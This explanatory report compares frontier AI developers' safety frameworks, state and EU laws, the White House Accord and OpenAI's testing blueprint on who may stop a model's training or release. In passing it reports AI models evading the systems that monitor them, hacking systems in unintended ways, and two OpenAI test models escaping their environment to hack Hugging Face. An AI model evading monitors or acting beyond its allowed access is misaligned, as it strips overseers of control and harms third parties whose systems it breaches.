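# Who should decide when a frontier AI model may be trained, tested and released: the developers' positions compared

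## The decisions in dispute and the powers a gatekeeper can have

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A few companies, the frontier developers, build almost all of these models. By default, each company decides when to train a model, what dangers to test it for and when to release it to customers. Most have published a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do about them. Whether this self-regulation is enough has become one of the main disputes in AI policy. Some developers want to keep making these decisions themselves, some want a government agency or a supervised industry body to make them, and some want rival companies or nations to slow down together.

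Six companies figure most in the dispute. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, is Google's AI laboratory and makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in AI for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Microsoft builds its own models and also sells other companies' models. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, makes Grok.

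Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all published their views within five weeks in the summer of 2026, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* matched each man with an existing institution. Amodei wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can keep an aircraft on the ground. Hassabis wants something like FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision, and Altman something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. These labels are useful but imprecise, because each institution has several powers and a proposal can borrow only some of them. A chief executive's article may also differ in emphasis from the company's policy statement. Altman wrote about an international forum, whereas *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, by OpenAI's head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026), gave most space to American state laws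 and federal testing.

The question became urgent in 2026 largely because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding exploitable software flaws that Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, described banks, critical infrastructure and national security as exposed. Amodei is not a neutral source, since his company sells the model and was promoting a bill of its own, but the US government acted on the same fear. Axios counted two federal interventions that summer, the first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and the second over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. AI was also doing a growing share of AI research. According to Amodei, models went in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If that trend continues, it will lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building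 their successors. A model could then have large effects before any customer used it.

### Where a model can be held back

A safety gate is a point at which work on a model, or its use, cannot proceed without someone's approval. The gatekeeper is whoever can give or refuse that approval. An imaginary model, Heron, illustrates where the gates could be placed.

Heron begins as a plan for a large training run. Its developer reserves many thousands of chips for several months. A gatekeeper who refuses at this point prevents every later danger from Heron, but has the least evidence to go on, because nobody has yet seen what the model can do. The developer saves copies of the model during training and can test each one, so a gatekeeper could also decide partway through whether the run may continue.

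Once Heron works, the company's engineers get it first. This is called internal use, meaning that the company uses the model in its own business, before any release or without one. Heron writes code, runs experiments and helps prepare the training of its successor. There are risks even before Heron has customers. A thief could copy the parameters, or Heron, with wide access to the company's computers, could get around the systems that monitor it. A tester who receives the model a few weeks before launch will miss most of this stage. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to the company, has a better chance of seeing it.

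The next step is pre-release evaluation, in which company staff and outside testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before outside customers get the model. In the United States, the government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Suppose the testers find that Heron, with its safeguards off, can break into a water utility's control software, and that a patient user can get around those safeguards with an afternoon of prompting. Someone must then decide whether this is serious enough to keep Heron off the market.

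That judgment is the release decision. The developer may support it with a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the planned step is safe enough. The developer can also release the model in stages, first to vetted security firms and later to the public. Whether the decision can be reversed depends mostly on the form of the release. The company can restrict Heron or switch it off if it runs on the company's own computers, but if Heron is released as an open-weight model, strangers will have copies within hours and nobody can recall them.

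Two months after launch, a researcher publishes a trick that defeats Heron's safeguards, and the gatekeeper must decide whether to withdraw the model. Hospitals and banks have built services on Heron, so withdrawing it would be far more disruptive than refusing its release would have been. But the gatekeeper also has much better evidence, because it can now see how people use the model.

### The powers that the debate runs together

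The powers an outside body might hold at any of these stages vary widely, and people who call for "oversight" often don't say which they mean.

The mildest power is the power to be informed. An agency that has it relies on the company to disclose that Heron exists, what the company's tests found and when the launch will be. The power to test removes that dependence, since the agency's own experts can examine the model for problems the company missed or played down. But if the agency can only test, the company still decides when to launch.

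If the agency has the power to recommend, it can advise, privately or publicly, that Heron should wait. The company can ignore this advice without breaking any law, although a published warning could scare off customers and would look bad in a later lawsuit. These risks can lead the company to delay a model, but the agency's influence is weakest when the company has the most to gain from going ahead.

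The power to block is legal authority, and it takes two forms. The law can bar Heron from launching until the agency approves it, in which case an overworked agency delays every model. Or it can allow the launch unless the agency objects by a deadline, and then every model launches if the agency is too busy to object in time. The power to block also includes authority to withdraw a released model, but a legislature can grant that authority separately, so an agency that never saw Heron before launch could still order it off the market.

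The power to set the pace for all developers differs from the power to block individual models, because an agency could judge each model correctly and still have no control over how fast the field moves. If the agency blocks Heron and a rival launches an equally capable model the following week, the block has delayed the public's exposure to that level of capability by only a week. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. It works only if it binds all the developers who could otherwise take the lead, including those abroad.

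A law can combine these powers by stage, for example by requiring notice of a training run and testing before release, and granting authority to withdraw the model afterwards. Two companies can therefore both ask for government testing but want the government to have very different powers. Amodei wants testing to come with a government power to block a release. In his statement, Lehane gives CAISI a central part in testing but doesn't mention authority to stop a model.

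### What four laws already require

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, and all three leave the release decision with the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) set the pattern. Its main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), requires such a company to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day it releases a model, the company must also publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Internal use does not trigger the public report, because the act counts a model as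 deployed only when a third party gets it. Instead, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

This is a power to be informed. Heron's developer could publish a report describing the water-utility result in full and release the model the same afternoon. The release itself would breach the act only if the company's own framework ruled it out, and the state attorney general could then sue for a penalty of at most $1 million. The act provides for injunctions only to protect employees from retaliation for reporting dangers. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

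In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have forbidden a developer to release a model that the developer itself judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, recounts that the governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the resulting amendment in March 2026. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, removed the ban by replacing the whole article of law with one close to California's.

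One clause in the New York text creates a register of companies, though it resembles a gate because no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. It need not include anything about what the model can do. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day.

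Illinois adopted the same register and added a yearly independent audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, Illinois General Assembly) is the first state law to require one, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the act, the auditor may have no financial interest in the company, sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The audit gives outsiders a way to check the company's word, but it is not tied to any particular launch, and the auditor cannot delay one. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, through the civil penalties listed in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

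| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Company must register | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
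| Public body can stop a release | No | No | No |

Lehane credits the three states with building democratic oversight into the release of frontier models. That is fair if oversight means being informed. But the laws leave the decision to release with the developers, so they fall short of Lehane's own principle that critical decisions should not rest solely with frontier labs. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major one. A federal law could displace (preempt) the state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way in that case. The federal executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary regime.

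The European Union's AI Act gives a public body, the European Commission, much more power. Under *Article 52*, in the Commission's official text, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing a computing threshold or of learning that it will cross it, which can happen during training. *Recital 112*, part of the act's preamble as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the reason that developers plan large training runs and allocate the computing power in advance. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development as well as from sale. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission test models, appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code.

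Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine for ignoring such a request of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent. No American state can fine a developer more than $3 million for a violation of these acts. The Commission does not run an approval system, however. It could in principle send Heron's developer a request before launch, since it may have known of the model since training, but nothing in these articles obliges the developer to wait for approval.

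These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission plans to use them sparingly. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with developers as the first choice, with formal measures if talks are not enough. If a developer offers commitments during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph sees a more practical limit in the size of the EU's AI Office, which does this work for the Commission. The unit that oversees the most capable models is small, and there are even fewer qualified outside evaluators. A report by the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

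## The company decides, under its own policy and outside audit

The simplest reason for leaving the decision with the company is that every developer employs the people who built its models, whereas the EU's AI Office has only a small unit to judge frontier models. The company's staff have watched the model since the early weeks of training, and they know things that an outside tester would need months to find out. Some evidence exists only inside the company. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, the company can judge whether a model has begun to accelerate AI research partly from the company's own rate of progress, which a test of the finished model would not reveal.

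A company can also act faster than an agency. If Heron's safeguards fail on a Saturday night, its developer can restrict the model before Sunday morning without notifying anyone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a fast track for such cases, in which the head of an internal advisory group works out an immediate response with the company's leaders. But this shows only that the company should be able to stop a model at once, which it still could if an agency had that power too.

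Written rules also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its safety framework since September 2023, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons in a change log. The original policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as grounds for stricter safeguards. A year later Anthropic concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify them. It also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six because the shorter one left its testers too little time to improve their methods. In 2026 it revised its definition of automated AI research twice. A statute passed in 2023 would probably have kept the first version of each rule in force. On the other hand, the people who decide that a rule is out of date are the people it would restrict, and outsiders can't easily tell whether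 a change fixes a mistake or makes the rule easier to meet.

A company's inside knowledge also does not settle every question. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In February 2026, it determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

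### How the race to the top is meant to work

Those arguments concern one company and its own model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues more broadly that a careful company can make its competitors more careful without any authority over them. He calls this the "race to the top".

The process works mainly through recruitment. When a company adopts a costly safety practice, researchers who value the practice may choose to work there. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He reports that once a few have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure. Safety techniques spread more directly, because any rival can copy a published method, and published risk analyses help the public and legislators see what to ask of every company.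 Amodei likens the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because it is decentralized and people tend to underestimate it.

He does not mean that the careful company should hurry to build powerful AI before the careless ones do, though he concedes that the two are hard to separate. The leading company has the most influence on the others, but staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

Amodei's evidence on recruitment is his own recollection, without figures, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) says this encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months. OpenAI's framework partly supports this claim. In its footnotes, OpenAI acknowledges that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's and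 that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. California, New York and the EU then required such frameworks by law.

So more companies did adopt frameworks. Whether the frameworks also became stricter depends on who can apply them and who can change them.

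### Who decides inside each company

The three oldest frameworks differ most in how clearly they identify the person responsible.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Trigger for holding back a release | A model able to automate AI research, in two situations that depend on rivals | "High" capability without sufficient safeguards | A capability threshold with unacceptable remaining risk |
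| Trigger for halting development | Same as for release | "Critical" capability, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A capability threshold with inadequate security |
| Changes to the rule | Board approves, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chief executive or delegate, after internal advice | Google's corporate governance bodies review them |

OpenAI has the simplest chain of command. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, because the framework expressly denies the group any ability to "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision.

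The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels of capability in each. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. This promise can stop development during training, which many frameworks and most laws cannot do, although OpenAI also writes the standard for ending the halt. The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026.

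At Google DeepMind, an "appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before a model that has crossed a threshold goes to customers. At the higher thresholds, the company's staff must also supply a safety case. If the danger is that the model could accelerate AI research, high-risk internal use, such as letting the model build security systems, needs the same approval. Further development needs adequate security for the model's parameters but not this approval. Google DeepMind does not identify the function, and its framework's section on governance is a single paragraph about reviews and escalation. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update overall but finds this section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgment.

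At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide together. They approve a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for unusually capable models. The report also needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who elect some of the company's directors, if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are already dangerous.

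The choice of thresholds would strongly affect the decision on Heron. OpenAI would probably classify Heron as High because it can break into a water utility, so the chief executive would have to decide whether safeguards that fail after an afternoon of prompting are sufficient. At Google DeepMind, if the result reached the cyber threshold, the decision could depend partly on whether similar models were already on the market with few protections. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research, but none specifically for cyberattacks. Its officers could still hold Heron back at their discretion.

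Meta replaced its framework in April 2026, which shows that it can rewrite its own rule. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the new Advanced AI Scaling Framework as broader and more rigorous than the old one. According to Meta, it defines the threats to consider, how to test for them and the thresholds for deployment. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes how the company applied the framework to one model. Meta tested for chemical and biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks, judged the remaining risk acceptable and launched the model in its own assistant. Meta therefore set the standard, ran the evaluations and made what its report calls "our launch decision".

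xAI has a Risk Management Framework, which METR includes in its comparison. METR names capability thresholds, the points at which a model would need new protections, as a common element of these policies.

### What became of Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic's original policy contained the strongest promise of restraint that any of these companies had made in writing. The research institute GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise remained in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

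Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional commitment. Anthropic now lists what it will do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding standards are in the industry list, and the company says it cannot commit to following them on its own. It instead promises regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals, and describes the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

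Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. The results of an extensive laboratory trial were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Second, politics had turned against regulation, so the government action that Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would prompt had not come. Third, one company might be unable to put the highest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cited a finding by the research organization RAND that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

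These reasons rest on an argument about competition. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. That may well be right, but Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. It gave up the pledge because it expected that keeping it would become too great a competitive disadvantage.

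The current policy still obliges Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it arrives as AI-driven research is doubling the rate of progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it must wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic has no duty to wait when rivals are close behind and one of them has not contained the risk, which is also when a pause would hurt it most.

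In April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider it. But any company is free to pause, and the original pledge was valuable because it limited Anthropic's freedom to choose whether to do so.

OpenAI had loosened its own rule in April 2025, ten months before version 3.0. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Under the revised rule, it can reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the rival's release, find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are serious, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. Google DeepMind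 may also count weak protections on other companies' models as a reason to accept more risk from its own.

A careless competitor can therefore lower the standard at all three companies. Amodei relies on competition to spread good practice, but it can also spread bad practice, and little stops a company that both writes and applies its own rule from copying it. Anthropic seems to accept this. It writes in its policy that the best way to put its industry standards into effect is probably for third parties to supervise all relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

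### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The accord supports self-regulation with outside audits. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir attended but did not sign. Microsoft's absence from the signatories is notable because it builds frontier models and has its own safety framework.

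The accord is about a page long and sets out four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the first as internal monitoring of what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, a clause that came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed such incidents. Because this layer begins during training, it also covers internal use.

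The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), requires the company to "empower" this team but gives it no specific power over a launch.

The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, which is the accord's main addition to the companies' frameworks. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing when the company thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a highly capable model is involved and the public risk report omits important information. Under the accord, every signatory works with an outside assessor. But the assessor checks only whether the company's controls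 operate as intended, not whether the model is safe to release, so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed.

The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it must make sure the company fixes the problems they find. Of the four layers, this committee is in the best position to hold a model back because it can pressure the chief executive. But it is still part of the company, and its directors also have duties to shareholders who may want the model released.

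The accord is voluntary, not legally enforceable, and has no penalties, although the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. According to Business Standard, it sets up neither a common, government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two companies could both report a successful audit after very different examinations. The four layers send the auditor's findings to the board committee but don't require the company to publish them. If the auditor found that Heron's monitoring had failed, the accord would not require Heron to tell the public or the government. The Illinois audit law is stronger on enforcement because it carries fines.

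Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarized the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg regarded the accord as a starting point for industry standards and said its several layers of audit and review should give people more confidence in the technology. Amodei signed it too, but by November he was proposing that Congress require testing and auditing.

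## OpenAI's proposal: the government must test, but may not block

The White House Accord lets each company choose its own auditor and carries no penalties. Four months earlier, OpenAI had asked Congress for something with more legal force. Its nine-page blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), proposed that federal law require the government to test the most capable models before public release. CAISI would test the models and could make recommendations, but the government would have no authority to block a model that tested badly. The developer would still decide whether to release it.

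### From building the agency to releasing a model

OpenAI wants Congress to build up CAISI first, then add new duties gradually, each with the people and money to carry it out. The agency would become permanent, with its own legal authority and budget, and its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet-level official. It could hire quickly and at competitive pay, as the federal semiconductor program does, and researchers from outside government could serve temporary tours there. Other agencies would lend it staff and share data on cyberattacks and on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It would also need access to classified computers powerful enough to run frontier models.

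Developers would have to submit the most capable models once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. OpenAI doesn't propose a date or say who would decide that CAISI was ready. CAISI would examine what each model can do, how well its safeguards work and how risky the finished product is. A later version would need a new evaluation only if it crossed a threshold set in advance.

Suppose CAISI finds that Heron can break into a water utility and that its safeguards are easy to get around. It might recommend that the developer sell Heron only to vetted security firms until the safeguards improve. The developer could follow all or part of this advice, or launch Heron for everyone the next day, because OpenAI says CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". Whatever the developer chose, it would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

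The law would also give CAISI a deadline, though OpenAI doesn't suggest a number of days. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. For example, if the deadline were 30 days and CAISI could run only two evaluations at once, three companies might submit models in the same week, and the third model could legally be released untested.

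Two other parts of the plan extend beyond the launch. Outside organizations certified by CAISI would periodically assess the leading developers, looking at internal use, the security of model parameters, monitoring and progress toward recursive self-improvement. They would report their findings to CAISI, so the government would learn something about the months when only its developer was using Heron. Federal agencies would also have to stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation. This ban would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate, but a model that had been evaluated and done badly could still qualify for federal use.

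### The reasons for withholding a power to block

OpenAI asks policymakers to be realistic about how hard it is to build a new institution. A shortage of testers is a good reason not to make every launch wait for CAISI's approval, but a weaker reason to deny CAISI any power to object before a deadline. OpenAI says CAISI should be able to take on new responsibilities as risks become clearer, which leaves room for a stronger agency later, but it doesn't include authority over releases among those responsibilities.

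The company also wants to protect what it calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models in small steps and learning from each one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses, when it still expected human-level AI to arrive suddenly. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Releases show how people misuse a model and give society time to adapt. A gatekeeper who demanded full proof of safety before every launch would prevent the company from gathering much of that evidence.

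This argument is strongest for a model that runs on the company's own computers, where the company can correct mistakes. It is much weaker for an open-weight model, or where the first serious misuse could be a catastrophe. It also isn't an argument against letting a regulator withdraw models after release, a power the blueprint also omits. If the best evidence arrives after launch, a regulator would have most use for that power then.

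OpenAI's third reason is that good evaluation needs "multiple sources of expertise rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". In context, this is an argument about who tests a model. OpenAI wants companies to remain free to share a model with independent researchers before or during CAISI's review, which seems sensible because different testers find different problems. But someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and under the blueprint the developer alone makes that decision.

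The libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* makes a fuller argument than OpenAI does against a power to block. It warns that an administration with wide latitude to shut down models could use it against companies whose models produce content the administration dislikes. Cato still goes further than OpenAI's plan by accepting a narrow power to block. It asks for a clear, largely objective threshold of catastrophic risk and for the government to defend any shutdown before a judge.

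### What Altman asked of Congress

Altman was in Washington that week to meet congressional leaders. According to the Miami Herald's *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*, a company statement said he would oppose proposals to make developers get government approval before releasing new models, and would ask for more money for testing at the Commerce Department. The department's tests did not oblige companies to change their products, and Altman wanted to keep it that way. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he also wanted the department to add scientists who know cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

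Days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that asked companies to give the government their models for up to 30 days of testing before full release. Compliance was voluntary, and Stanciuc read Altman's visit as an argument for keeping it that way. That reading fits Altman's emphasis on funding but not OpenAI's blueprint, which would eventually make testing compulsory and leave only the company's response to the results voluntary.

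OpenAI acted consistently with both documents that month. It agreed to the voluntary review in the same week (Dent, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, 2026). It later accepted a restricted launch of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, though Altman told employees this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

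### Democratic rules and private decisions

OpenAI's first principle is hard to reconcile with its procedure. In the blueprint, OpenAI argues that democratic governments, not companies alone, should have the final say over which rules and safeguards apply and how companies answer for their conduct. It adds that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation. Yet if CAISI advised against releasing Heron, a single company would still decide whether to release it.

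OpenAI could answer that setting rules is different from applying them. Legislatures set speed limits, but drivers don't need permission for each trip. Similarly, Congress would require developers to assess severe risks, put "appropriate safeguards" in place and explain why any remaining risk is acceptable. An independent auditor would check compliance every year. A company would have to publish CAISI's findings, so it could not quietly override them, and customers and legislators could react. If the model then caused severe harm, the company would face liability, and OpenAI says the law should not give companies blanket protection from such liability.

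This system is coherent for ordinary dangers, and many industries work under something like it. Whether it could handle the dangers OpenAI has in mind depends on details that the company mostly leaves to others. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a provision-by-provision markup of the blueprint that focuses on those details.

One problem is that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI proposes that CAISI work with developers and others on methods for measuring self-improvement. Until such methods exist, a company that disliked a finding could dispute the test itself, and its published response might look as credible as the warning. The markup also notes that "severe risk" is undefined, although the duties on evaluation, whistleblowers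 and liability all depend on it. Such definitions can take years to settle. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

The deadline is another weak point. Since the developer may launch if the evaluation is unfinished, the markup concludes that the gate constrains developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to finish on time. A company under this system would benefit more from a slow, underfunded CAISI than from a good one, so it is to OpenAI's credit that it asks Congress to fund CAISI well. But more staff would only ensure that the advice arrived in time, not that anyone had to follow it. The Institute for Security and Technology also questions the plan to create a private industry of certified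 assessors. It suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs to examine.

The rest of the system would have to rely on liability for enforcement. According to the markup, liability is also the hardest piece to pin down, because OpenAI states it as a single principle. The most important unsettled question is whether a court would treat a company's refusal to follow CAISI's advice as evidence of negligence. If so, the company's lawyers would take every recommendation seriously, and CAISI might rarely need the power to block. If a company could instead defend itself by showing that it had completed the evaluation and published a response, the process might even protect it from liability.

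Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* makes a more basic objection to relying on liability at all. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if someone can pay for the harm afterward, and it argues that nobody can pay for a catastrophe. It proposes licensing, testing before deployment and legal authority to halt an activity in advance, for both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI accepts part of the premise. In July, Lehane wrote that CAISI could move safety toward preventing harm and away from relying mainly on accountability afterward. Under the blueprint, however, CAISI could only foresee harm, and preventing it would still be left to the company.

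OpenAI wants "enforceable consequences" for companies that break the law's transparency, reporting and safety rules, but proposes no amounts. If Congress copied the state laws, the largest fine would be $3 million, which is trivial compared with the revenue from a frontier model. Enforcement would also depend on the administration in power, which could be lenient with companies it favors. Weak enforcement would matter more because OpenAI wants the federal law to preempt state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could displace those laws before the federal system works.

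Even without a power to block releases under the testing statute, the government might block them under another law. If CAISI reported that Heron could shut down water supplies across the country, officials would probably look for such a law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreign access to two Anthropic models, and the company briefly had to disable them, as Fortune (2026) reported. A government that acts in this way has no agreed threshold, deadline or settled appeal procedure to follow. Lehane made a similar complaint in July, writing that an "undefined federal process" would not produce a coherent safety regime. A narrow power to block, with written criteria, might give developers more of the predictability that OpenAI wants than withholding the power would.

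### OpenAI's position since September

OpenAI's tone changed in late summer, after two models it was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Lehane also said that a national law should include a mechanism for a pause. This was the closest OpenAI had come to asking for a legal power to stop development, but he did not say who would trigger the pause.

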